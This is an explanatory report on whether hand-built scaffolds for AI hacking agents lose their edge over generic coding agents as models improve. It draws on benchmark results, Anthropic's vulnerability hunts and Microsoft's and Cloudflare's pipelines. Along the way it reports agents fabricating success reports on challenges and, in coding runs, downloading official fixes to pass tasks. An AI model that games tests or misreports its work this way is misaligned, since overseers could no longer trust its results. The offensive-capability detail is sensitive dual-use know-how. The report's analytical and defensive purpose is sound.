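# Do Hand-Built Scaffolds for AI Hacking Agents Lose Their Advantage as Models Improve?

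## What a hacking scaffold is and how its advantage is measured

An AI hacking agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act on other computers. Given a target such as a website or a company network, it looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. It usually does this in a penetration test, an attack that the owner of a system has authorised to learn where the system is weak. The language model alone, or base model, only produces text. The software around it is the scaffold, often also called the harness.

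Since 2023, researchers and companies have built many scaffolds specifically for hacking. PentestGPT, an early one, still needed a person to type in the commands and copy back the results. Over the same years, base models became much better at programming, and general coding agents appeared that can also hack, though nobody designed them for it. It is now unclear whether a scaffold made by security specialists still helps once the model is good, or whether its advantage shrinks with each new model. The answer depends partly on what "advantage" means.

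### The agent loop

Nearly all of these agents run the same loop. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and the available actions. The model replies with an action, typically a shell command or a short program. The scaffold runs it and adds the output to the model's next input. This repeats until the model submits an answer or the run hits a limit on time, money or turns.

*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing models on interactive coding, formally defines the loop between agent and environment. At step t, the agent issues an action a(t), which moves the environment from state s(t) to s(t+1) and returns an observation o(t+1), such as printed output. The agent cannot see the state directly. A "submit" action ends the episode, and a reward function then assigns a number r between 0 and 1, where 1 means a completed task. The success rate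 is the share of episodes with r = 1.

*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that most hacking benchmarks record only an all-or-nothing score. An agent that gets everything right except the last step scores zero, the same as one that never got started.

### What a specialised scaffold adds

The base model's only record of earlier turns is the text that the scaffold gives it. After a few dozen commands, that text is long and mostly irrelevant, and much of scaffold design is meant to deal with this problem. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) catalogued the components of the published designs in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*.

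Tool wrappers come first because much security software is designed for a human at the keyboard. Some programs print thousands of lines, and others keep a session open for more input, so a loop that waits for each command to finish gets stuck. A wrapper gives the model a simpler way to call the program and trims its output. EnIGMA, an agent for security competitions, keeps a debugger session open across turns. In Incalmo, a system for attacking whole networks, the model gives only a high-level instruction, and ordinary code turns it into commands.

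Many scaffolds also split the work between a planner and one or more executors, each with its own prompt and transcript. Happe and Cito (2026) describe a small version in *Cochise*. Their planner keeps a written tree of tasks and hands out one at a time. A fresh executor carries out each task and returns a summary, and the scaffold then discards the executor along with its failed commands and noisy output. This keeps every transcript short, but anything the summary leaves out is lost.

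Memory components deal with the same problem inside a single long run. A password found in the first few minutes may matter hours later, when it is in the middle of a huge transcript and models tend to overlook it. The crudest fix is to cut long outputs. When a shell command returns more than 30,000 characters, the AutoPentest scaffold keeps only the first 3,000 and the last 3,000. Other scaffolds have a model summarise older material as the transcript fills up, or make the agent write important finds in a notebook outside the transcript.

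A knowledge base gives the model information newer than its training data, which it needs because new vulnerabilities appear daily. The scaffold searches a library of exploit guides, write-ups of solved challenges and standard catalogues, and pastes the closest matches into the prompt. This can backfire because a similarity search rates two versions of a program as almost identical even when only one has the flaw. Some scaffolds also include playbooks, which are written procedures for how to search, what to check and what evidence to require.

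Another component is the validator, a program or separate agent that checks whether a reported success is real. Models can report successes that never happened. Eight of the thirteen open-source scaffolds that Peng and colleagues tested produced a made-up answer on at least one challenge, sometimes by mistaking an encoded string for the real answer. In a competition, the organisers' answer checker catches these errors. A real network has no such checker, so a validator probably matters more in practice than benchmark scores suggest.

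Scaffolds usually combine several of these parts, and Happe and Cito complain that this makes it hard to tell how much any one of them improves on a simple agent. The standard remedy is an ablation, an experiment that removes or swaps one part and keeps the rest. According to He and colleagues, D-CIPHER, a system with three kinds of agent, solved 19.0% of one set of competition tasks, and 14.0% when its designers removed the planner.

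### The generic agent

A generic agent has the loop, a shell, access to files, perhaps a browser, and short instructions. The most minimal one in common use, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool, the bash shell. It does not manage the transcript, so the run stops when the text exceeds what the model can take in.

"Generic" here describes what a scaffold is for, not its size, so it also covers coding products such as Claude Code and Codex, which contain a great deal of engineering of their own. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) puts Claude Code and the other large scaffolds in its comparison at 293,000 to 600,000 lines of code. Cochise, a scaffold written for penetration testing, has 630 lines.

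Hacking scaffolds and general-purpose coding agents can also overlap. The current PentestGPT runs on top of Claude Code, so comparing the two measures what a security layer adds to Claude Code.

### Where the scores come from

Most results come from capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden string, the flag, from a vulnerable system. The XBOW benchmark is a public set of 104 web CTF challenges. The company XBOW commissioned penetration-testing firms to write them from scratch and kept them confidential until release, to lower the chance that models had seen the answers in training.

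CyberGym tests something closer to a security researcher's work. It contains 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, which the agent has to reproduce.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which the agent must chain several steps across machines. GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a range that recurs in this literature, has five Windows servers in three administrative domains. In Happe and Cito's set-up, the agent starts with control of one machine inside the network and tries to take over the domains.

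### Defining the advantage

Write S(m, x) for the share of tasks that base model m solves inside scaffold x. The scaffold advantage for that model is

A(m) = S(m, specialised) − S(m, generic)

where both agents get the same tasks, the same budget and the same number of attempts. The erosion claim is that A(m) falls as m improves. It does not require A(m) to reach zero, and it is compatible with the specialised scaffold scoring higher every year.

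This definition still leaves a choice about how to measure the advantage. Suppose a weak model solves 20% of tasks in a generic agent and 40% in a specialised scaffold, and a later, stronger model solves 90% and 95%.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Generic agent | 20% | 90% |
| Specialised scaffold | 40% | 95% |
| Gap in percentage points, A(m) | 20 | 5 |
| Ratio of the two scores | 2.00 | 1.06 |
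| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 2.11 |
| Reduction in failures | a quarter (80% to 60%) | a half (10% to 5%) |

The odds of success are successes divided by failures. A 20% success rate is odds of 0.25 and a 40% rate is odds of 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.67. For the stronger model, the odds are 9 and 19, so the odds ratio is 2.11.

The scaffold's advantage has shrunk sharply in percentage points and slightly in odds. For anyone who cares about the vulnerabilities an agent misses, though, the scaffold has become more useful, because it now removes half of the failures, up from a quarter.

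Of the 15 points by which the gap shrank, 14 would have disappeared even if the scaffold's effect on the odds had stayed the same. Multiplying the stronger model's odds by the same 2.67 would have raised it from 90% to 96%, a gap of only 6 points.

Published claims often give a scaffold's advantage in points. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a study of software-engineering agents, reports that the fuller OpenCode scaffold beat mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with the model Qwen3-Max and by 2.67 points with its successor, Qwen3.7-Max. It concludes that stronger Qwen models rely less on the extra scaffolding. That may be right, but a shrinking gap in points does not establish it unless we also know how close both scores were to the maximum.

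Item response theory addresses this by placing agents and tasks on a common scale of ability and difficulty, usually in log-odds. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats an agent's ability as the sum of a model part and a scaffold part. If that were exactly true, a scaffold would give every model the same boost in ability, and erosion in points would be purely an effect of the scale. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) adds a third term for the particular pairing of model and scaffold, and real erosion would have to appear in that term. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the term is statistically necessary but small, accounting for 9% of the variance in ability. However, 93 of the 111 models in that analysis appear in only one scaffold, which is too few to compute A(m) for them.

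The odds ratio, however, is noisy when scores are close to 100%. On the 104 XBOW challenges, scores of 90% and 95% mean about ten and five failures. If the specialised scaffold failed two more challenges, the odds ratio would drop from 2.11 to about 1.47.

### Ceilings, floors and the meaning of "better"

A ceiling effect occurs when differences shrink as scores approach the maximum. Happe and Cito encountered one on GOAD, where Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 tied, each taking over all three domains in three of five runs. Opus compromised accounts more than twice as fast (37.8 per hour against 15.8), though both rates varied a lot between runs. They conclude that targets of this difficulty leave little headroom.

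Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing a mid-strength model, reasoning that a frontier model would solve all the easier tasks and shrink the differences between scaffolds. That is sensible for ranking scaffolds, but harder tasks would be the better fix, because a single model gives only one value of A(m) and so can't show whether the advantage erodes as models improve.

Floor effects can also distort the measured advantage. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran five scaffolds, none of them for hacking, on four small models. Their own scaffold had the highest average at every size, but they could not say whether scaffold effects grew or shrank as models got larger. One scaffold required a reply format that no small model could follow, so its scores stayed near the bottom while the others rose, and including it made the spread between scaffolds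 appear to grow. At the largest size, the top two scaffolds both got full marks on eight of the eighteen tasks, which made the lead appear to shrink. A model from a different family also produced a peak in the middle of the size range.

Testing whether the advantage shrinks as m improves requires a measure of m's capability. Parameter count is a poor measure. On Wang and Huang's tasks, a model with 35.5 billion parameters scored below one with 4.7 billion. Using S(m, generic) is also a problem, because the same score is subtracted in A(m). A lucky run by the generic agent would make the model look stronger and the advantage look smaller, producing a decline by chance. Measuring capability on a separate benchmark or with a fresh set of runs avoids this.

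### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A(m) measures the scaffold's effect only if both agents have the same base model, tasks, number of attempts, token budget and hints, and if as much effort went into making the generic agent work as the scaffolded one. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared ARTEMIS, a specialised scaffold, with several other agents. Codex ran on GPT-5 and Claude Code on Claude Sonnet 4, so only some of the comparisons hold the model constant. ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours, and only the first ten counted, while the other agents stopped whenever they finished. Staying productive for ten hours is arguably part of what a good scaffold provides, but it would have been fairer to compare ARTEMIS with a generic agent that was restarted until it had also worked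 for ten hours.

The number of attempts matters because results vary by chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) argue that most scaffold comparisons lack a control in which the same agent is rerun with nothing changed. They cite ten such reruns on SWE-bench Verified whose scores differed by up to 6 points. By their estimate, a test with 45 tasks detects a true difference of a dozen points only about half the time, and detecting a 5-point difference four times in five takes around 445 tasks. XBOW has 104 tasks, so a single run on it cannot reliably show a 5-point gap.

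Scaffolds given equal time can use very different budgets. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave every scaffold the same time limit on each of 33 challenges, but Claude Code used $5,122 worth of model calls, while CAI, a security scaffold, used $727. Peng and colleagues fixed the model, the tasks and the number of runs, but generally kept each scaffold's default limit on rounds. In the coding study *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in which tasks got solved, but the model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. Under a tight token cap, that difference in token use could affect the score.

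Hints can affect results more than any other factor. In one experiment that He and colleagues describe, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of 15 real vulnerabilities when the prompt included the public description of the flaw, and 7% when it did not. A knowledge base or playbook can contain similar hints, especially if its author had already seen the tasks. Internet access can also give either agent this kind of help. Liu and Han discarded their early coding runs after finding that agents had downloaded the official fix in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

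Equal effort is the hardest condition to check, and unequal effort favours the agent the experimenters built themselves. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues developed one of their security scaffolds with an automated loop that rewrote its code and kept a rewrite only if it scored higher on training tasks from Cybench, the benchmark family they then tested on. They tested Claude Code as its maker shipped it, apart from patches to things like telemetry and routing. Such neglect can greatly lower an agent's score. In a coding comparison that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

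## The view that better models make specialised scaffolds unnecessary

People who expect the scaffold advantage to disappear usually argue from the history of AI. They typically cite a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. The essay does not mention security, and Sutton wrote it years before anyone built a hacking agent on a language model.

### Sutton's argument

The price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that as it keeps falling, general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake designs built on expert knowledge. According to Sutton, this takes only slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers nevertheless tend to design as if their computing power will never grow, in which case adding what people know about the problem would be one of the few ways to do better.

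The argument rests on four observations:

1. Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into AI systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even gets in the way of further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

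Sutton takes his examples from four fields. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go about twenty years later, in programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

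Sutton's third observation, that outdated knowledge is harmful and not merely useless, is the surprising one. He thinks it does harm because working on it takes time away from general methods, researchers become attached to their approach, and the additions complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

Sutton chose these cases for their prominence, so they show that the pattern occurs but not how often. The networks that won in computer vision also use one piece of human design, convolution, which is based on the fact that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image.

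### From chess to hacking scaffolds

Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, apply the lesson to hacking and write that it is "about to hit software security like a brick to the face". The essay's narrator, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting vulnerabilities for a living, had imagined a dedicated security agent with code indexers, model checkers and fuzzers (programs that feed software random input until it crashes). Then Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, explained a much simpler method. A trivial script prompts Claude Code to look for a vulnerability, once for each source file in a project. A second pass prompts it to check whether each reported flaw is real.

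The Ptaceks think this works because a frontier model has already absorbed vast amounts of source code and every documented class of bug. Finding a vulnerability mostly means matching those classes to new code and working out whether an attacker could reach the flaw. Success is easy to test, and an agent doesn't get bored. If they are right, a security-specific scaffold mostly supplies knowledge the model already has.

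They state the lesson more strongly than Sutton does. They say none of the hand-built expertise mattered, but Sutton says it always helps at first, so a scaffold that doubles an agent's score this year is not evidence against his view.

Developers of general agents make a similar argument about individual parts. Anthropic's Rajasekaran (2026), who built a scaffold for long coding projects, writes that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Hacking scaffolds can be read the same way. A planner rests on the assumption that the model will lose track of its plan, Incalmo on the assumption that a model writing its own commands for a network attack will get too many of them wrong, and a playbook on the assumption that the model won't think of looking in the right places. When the assumption is false for a new model, the part still uses tokens and may restrict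 what the model tries.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs too early when its transcript approached the maximum length, so engineers added resets that cleared the transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, and the resets became "dead weight". With the next model, Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed a step that divided the work into short sprints, but kept the planner because the model built less ambitious applications without it. An earlier, radically reduced scaffold had not matched the original's performance. This evidence is one developer's judgement of a few coding projects, with no benchmark score for each part removed.

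The abstract of a talk at Offensive AI Con, *From Benchmarks to Breaches* (2025), describes scaffolding as increasingly the main bottleneck for the models it was meant to help. Outside security, *Agent Harness Engineering* quotes Peak Ji, chief scientist of the agent company Manus, as saying that "we should be getting out of the model's way". Manus cut its agent's tools from dozens to fewer than 20. It also dropped a to-do file that had used about 30% of all tokens, but replaced it with a separate planning agent, so it did not remove its planning scaffold entirely.

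A(m) falls to zero if a specialised scaffold becomes unnecessary, and goes negative if the scaffold becomes a bottleneck. A ceiling effect can push the advantage towards zero but can't make it negative. So a security scaffold that clearly lowered a strong model's score, on tasks hard enough to leave room for improvement, would be much better evidence for Sutton's third observation than a shrinking gap.

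### The InterCode-CTF result

One early result appears to show specialised scaffolds losing their advantage. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 challenges from picoCTF, a high-school-level practice platform. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) of Palisade Research solved 81 of 85 tasks, or 95%, with a deliberately simple agent that had no interactive tools. EnIGMA had earlier solved 72 of 100, which its designers attributed to its interactive tools, and an agent from Google DeepMind had solved 24 of 81.

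At each turn, GPT-4o wrote a short thought and then a command. The reasoning model o1-preview wrote a plan once per attempt, before turn 12. An attempt could last up to 30 turns, and the agent got five attempts at each task, starting afresh each time.

The three scores come from different experiments, so the differences between them don't measure the effect of the scaffold. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0, an older model. Palisade's planner was o1-preview, which came out in the same month as the EnIGMA paper.

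The task sets also differ. Palisade left out 15 tasks because twelve needed internet resources that no longer existed, two needed vision, and one had an outdated answer. If EnIGMA failed all 15, it solved 72 of the other 85, or 85%. If it solved all 15, it solved 57 of the other 85, or 67%. So on the same tasks, Palisade's lead could have been from 11 to 28 percentage points.

Palisade also counted a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded, and retries alone can raise scores this much. With its most basic agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 tasks with one attempt each and 43 with ten.

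The models may also have memorised parts of the benchmark. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns and may just have been easy. Still, the researchers think the GPT models' training data probably included part of the benchmark, which might explain some of their lead over Gemini.

Nor was the agent entirely plain. It ran on Kali Linux, an operating system for penetration testers, with extra software that included a tool for cryptography challenges. The team had also improved it over several weeks. To see what mattered, the researchers changed one thing at a time:

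| Change to the agent | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o writes the plan instead of o1-preview | 79 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software | 78 |
| Commands time out after 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| Original method of reading the model's commands | 73 |
| GPT-4o-mini replaces GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |

Switching to the weaker model reduced the number of tasks solved by ten, more than any other change. Changing how the scaffold reads the model's commands, a function unrelated to hacking, reduced it by eight. The other changes each reduced it by two to four, differences small enough that chance could explain them.

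GPT-4o went from 26 solved tasks to 81 on the same benchmark, thanks to better agent design, retries and some planning help from o1-preview. This supports the narrower claim that, on easy challenges, good general-purpose scaffolding can work without the special tools that security researchers had thought important, more than the idea that scaffolds don't matter. Turtayev and colleagues themselves concluded that earlier studies had not brought out everything the models could do.

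### Anthropic's vulnerability hunts

Stronger evidence comes from real software. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic put Opus 4.6 in a virtual machine with current versions of open-source projects. They supplied standard utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using them and no custom scaffold. The work uncovered more than 500 validated high-severity vulnerabilities, some of them decades old.

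One example shows why proponents find this view persuasive. Opus 4.6 tried fuzzing Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, and then reading its code, but neither worked. It then searched the project's history, found an earlier security fix and looked for places where the same mistake remained. The model came up with this strategy without a playbook, though a specialist could easily have written one that included it.

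The search used no custom scaffold, but the figure of 500 also depended on later checks. The team concentrated on memory corruption because standard tools can detect it reliably, often through a crash. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked the remaining crashes, and human researchers validated the results. In a specialised scaffold, the validator would do much of this checking.

Anthropic's next project put more emphasis on such checks. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, report that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. They partly credit "task verifiers", trusted tools that let an agent check as it works whether it has reached its goal. The post also advertises jobs that include writing new scaffolds to find vulnerabilities, so Anthropic evidently thought scaffold design still needed work.

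The set-up for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was nearly as simple. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe running Claude Code in an isolated container with a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated, and a final agent checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

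Changing the model made a large difference. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, with the browser's sandbox removed. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this and attributes the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which is what Sutton would predict.

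Mythos Preview also made some human help unnecessary. An outside security company had shown that Opus 4.6 could exploit a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system if people guided it. Mythos Preview found and exploited the same flaw with no guidance after the initial request.

Later tests mostly kept to simple set-ups. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports how models performed on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Every model ran in the same scaffold with 300 turns. Mythos Preview used 21 of the flaws to run its own code in V8, and no other model did so with any of them. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 known vulnerabilities, each model ran in its developer's recommended scaffold, which for Claude was Claude Code. Mythos Preview exploited the intended vulnerability in 157 tasks, against 15 for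 Opus 4.6. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) tested six later models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, on 240 competition challenges and likewise left the scaffold in its default configuration.

All these tests show S(m, generic) rising quickly, but calculating A(m) also requires S(m, specialised), and Anthropic did not run a specialised scaffold on the same model. With Opus 4.6, a good one might have found the same 500 vulnerabilities, the same number at half the cost, or three times as many. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities real software contains, so even a count in the thousands does not show how many more a better scaffold could have found.

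ExploitBench comes closest to filling the gap. Besides Mythos Preview, its scoreboard lists one model that ran its own code in V8, on two of the 41 flaws and only with a proprietary scaffold. Mythos Preview beat it by a wide margin with the common scaffold, which is good evidence that changing the model can matter more than changing the scaffold. The scoreboard does not show whether the proprietary scaffold would improve Mythos Preview's results, because it does not include that combination. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. It gave Claude Code and purpose-built agents the same 30 web challenges and found comparable results.

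Anthropic also sells the model, so it has a commercial interest in showing that customers need little else. The internet company Cloudflare reports experience to the contrary. Anthropic's advice is also less radical than its headline results. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues recommend that defenders start designing scaffolds and procedures with current models to prepare for stronger ones. They seem to value the practice as much as the software, but their advice would still be strange if every scaffold became worthless with the next model.

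### What Sutton's argument does and does not rule out

Sutton objected to building what people have discovered into AI systems. He wanted designers to build in "only the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity", so that systems could make their own discoveries. His main examples were search and learning. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to some parts of a hacking scaffold than to others.

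A fixed sequence of attack stages is a clear example of what he opposed. It is based on how human testers like to work, and a model that finds a better order must either ignore the sequence or get worse results by following it. Most playbooks have the same weakness.

Running many agents in parallel is search in almost exactly Sutton's sense. Anthropic's thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw. If computation gets cheaper, the same script can do more runs without a redesign. Suppose that each run has a probability p of finding a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n runs finds it is then

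1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a 2% chance of success and the runs are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 runs succeeds. Real runs are not independent, because agents tend to find the same easy bugs again. This is why Anthropic starts each run on a different file.

More search also makes a validator more valuable. If 30 of those 100 runs end in a false report, someone has to pick out the real finding, and at that rate 10,000 runs would produce about 3,000 false reports. A chess program doesn't have this problem because the rules determine who has won. A hacking agent needs a similar way to confirm success, and a tool that reliably detects memory errors comes close. So Sutton's argument gives no reason to expect such validators to lose their value soon.

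However, validators can also contain a lot of human knowledge. Memory errors are unusually easy to confirm because they can crash the program. Nothing crashes when a login page admits the wrong person, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lose their near-perfect check for logic flaws like this. For these flaws, either a person has to write down what the software should allow, or the model has to work it out. Hand-written rules could go out of date just as a playbook does.

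Elaborate search doesn't always beat simple search. Palisade tried Tree of Thoughts, in which the agent generates five possible actions at each step, tries them all and keeps the two most promising. This method did no better than the simpler agent and worse than plain retries.

Some general-purpose parts of a scaffold become more useful as models improve. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic let models summarise their own transcripts when these grew too long. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of its budget for this. With the same set-up, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Part of that rise comes from the better models themselves, but the later models also gained from a larger budget. The model chooses what to keep, so the scaffold can become more useful as models choose better.

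Sutton's worry about wasted time also applies less to companies that build hacking agents. The researchers he wrote about could have worked on general methods instead, but a small security company can't train a frontier model and will get the next one whether or not it builds a scaffold. If the scaffold finds serious flaws in the months before that model arrives, it may well have been worth building, even if the company then throws it away.

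The Ptaceks also report doubts from two experienced colleagues, both of whom accept that agents will change the field. One, at a large software vendor, expects the advantage to stay with people who can give agents formal methods and program-analysis tools. That would count against the bare loop, but not necessarily against Sutton's argument. A model checker, for instance, searches systematically through the states a program can reach, and it can use more computation as it becomes available.

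The other doubt, which is harder to answer, comes from a researcher whom the Ptaceks call the smartest they know. This researcher expects agents to produce working attacks on nearly everything, but only as variations on documented techniques. Many hacking techniques have never been written down, so models can't have learned them from their training data. A playbook that contains such techniques is more likely than most to stay useful after a model upgrade, at least until someone publishes them or an agent rediscovers them.

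## The view that the scaffold outlasts any one model

Many companies that build scaffolds think the scaffold is a better investment than the model, because a new model replaces the old one every few months but the software around it can stay.

This view combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that specialised scaffolds help today, meaning that A(m) is above zero for current models. The second is that A(m) will not shrink as models improve. A scaffold could stay in use through ten generations of models while adding less to each new one.

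### A pipeline with replaceable models

The best-known statement of this view is Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed*, which announced MDASH in May 2026. MDASH uses more than 100 specialised agents to search source code for vulnerabilities. Several of its builders came from Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a $29.5 million automated bug-finding contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency.

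MDASH works in five stages. It first indexes the code and studies past changes to find where an attacker could get in. Auditor agents then scan the likely places, each looking for its own type of flaw, and write up what they suspect. Next, a separate group of agents argues for and against each suspected flaw. MDASH then merges reports of the same flaw. Finally, it tries to prove each flaw is real by building an input that triggers it, such as a document that crashes a PDF reader.

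Taesoo Kim, a Team Atlanta member who is now a vice-president at Microsoft, explains the design in Microsoft's *From research to reality*. An agent goes deeper when it looks for only one type of bug, because having to look for every type at once distracts it. The team creates new agents by studying past vulnerabilities that the existing agents miss. In the debate stage, one agent plays a developer who insists that the program is behaving as intended, and another plays an exploit writer who argues that the flaw is worth fixing. If they can't agree, MDASH marks the finding as doubtful and spends more effort checking it.

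Microsoft sums up the approach as "The model is one input. The system is the product." MDASH uses a strong model for difficult reasoning, cheaper models for the many debates, and a second strong model for an independent opinion. When a new model comes out, the team changes a setting and tests the new model against the current group. Everything else carries over, including plugins in which specialists have written down what they know about particular code. One plugin can build valid log files for CLFS, a Windows logging component, so that MDASH can test suspected flaws in it.

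The plugins are a good reason to think the scaffold will last, because Microsoft's private code is not in the training data of commercial models. Still, an agent searching the CLFS code can also read it, and a better model might work out the file format without the plugin, which would then only save time.

Microsoft's researchers used MDASH to find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and authentication code, four of them critical. MDASH also found all 21 flaws planted in a private driver that Microsoft uses for job interviews, with no false alarms. It rediscovered 27 of 28 past flaws in CLFS and all seven in another Windows component. The results are impressive, but Microsoft gives no figures for a generic agent on the same code.

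CyberGym allows a rough comparison. MDASH, using generally available models, reproduced 88.45% of the 1,507 vulnerabilities. The news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% in Anthropic's own tests. So the scaffold beat a model that was stronger than the ones it used and that few people could access. It reproduced about 80 more vulnerabilities than Mythos Preview and had nearly a third fewer failures, a difference too large to be chance.

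This gap is not A(m), because the models differ. If the best model inside MDASH was about as good as Opus 4.6, the advantage over a generic agent could be about 22 points. Some of that might come from combining several models or from spending more on each task. CyberGym's default setting also gives the agent a description of the flaw, so it hardly tests the ability to search unfamiliar code, which is what most of MDASH's agents are for.

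Microsoft also cites individual bugs to support its argument. One of the Windows flaws involved six source files, and the best evidence for it was that another part of the code handled the same situation correctly. Microsoft says that a model that sees only a single function can't find such bugs. That is surely true, but a generic agent with a shell can open all six files. Only a run with such an agent could show whether it would have noticed the inconsistency.

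According to Kim's interview, a general model with no specialisation runs alongside the 100 agents and catches more than half of all the bugs. Kim describes these bugs as relatively shallow, so the specialised agents seem to help mainly with the harder ones. It would be useful to know whether the general model's share rises with each new release, because that would mean the specialised agents are losing their advantage even while MDASH as a whole gets better.

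### What changed when Microsoft held the models fixed

Microsoft's later post *Beyond the benchmark* comes closer to an experiment. The team rebuilt the pipeline but kept the models from the first CyberGym test, so any gain would come from the scaffold. The new version reached 96.5%. Most of the improvement came from the early stages, which became better at separating the code under review from its surroundings and at finding where untrusted input enters.

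That score counts any crash, even one caused by a flaw other than the intended one, so it may not be comparable with the earlier 88.45%. In August, the security vendor TrendAI published a CyberGym table that lists MDASH at 91.0%, possibly because of stricter counting. The rebuild probably helped, but it is hard to say by how much.

MDASH failed on 52 tasks. In 34, it could not build a working proof, and in eight it never found the intended flaw. In the other ten, the scanning agents found the right flaw but the debating agents wrongly rejected it. Validators like these can therefore reject real flaws, which matters if a future model makes fewer false reports for them to catch.

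The team then tried newer models on the 52 failures, and MDASH solved 19 to 23 of them, depending on which model built the proofs. The newer models described flaws more concretely. For one bug, the old models had written vaguely about a "risk" during clean-up, while GPT-5.5 identified the line where the program released the memory, which gave the validators something to check.

Microsoft concludes that improvements to the scaffold and the models complement each other. But the experiment lacks the control that Liu and Han ask for, and the old models would probably also have solved some of the 52 on a second attempt.

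### Covering a large codebase

Cloudflare's case for scaffolds rests on the amount of code a large company has. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes tests of Mythos Preview on more than fifty of the company's own code repositories. Cloudflare's engineers had begun the year before by asking a generic coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. The agent found some but left most of the code unexamined.

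Cloudflare blames the way coding agents work. They follow one hypothesis at a time, which suits writing a feature, but vulnerability research means checking thousands of narrow possibilities. In a repository of 100,000 lines, a single session might usefully cover 0.1% of the places worth checking before the context window fills up. The agent then summarises its transcript to make room and may lose earlier findings.

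At that rate, a thousand sessions could cover everything if they never overlapped. If each session covered a random tenth of a percent instead, the formula for repeated runs, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives a coverage of only about 63% after a thousand sessions, and reaching 95% would take about 3,000. Something has to keep track of what the agents have already examined, and in Cloudflare's system the scaffold does this. It has eight stages:

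| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Agents read the repository, describe its structure and likely points of attack, and draw up a list of tasks |
| Hunt | About fifty agents at a time each look for one class of attack in one area, and can compile and run test code |
| Validation | A separate agent, which cannot report flaws of its own, tries to disprove each finding |
| Gap-filling | Areas that the hunters covered only thinly go back in the queue |
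| Deduplication | Findings with the same cause become one record |
| Tracing | For a flaw in shared code, agents check whether an attacker's input can reach it through each program that uses the code |
| Feedback | Each reachable flaw leads to new hunting tasks in the affected programs |
| Report | An agent writes up the findings in a fixed format |

Cloudflare considers tracing the most important stage, because a flaw that no attacker can reach is much less urgent.

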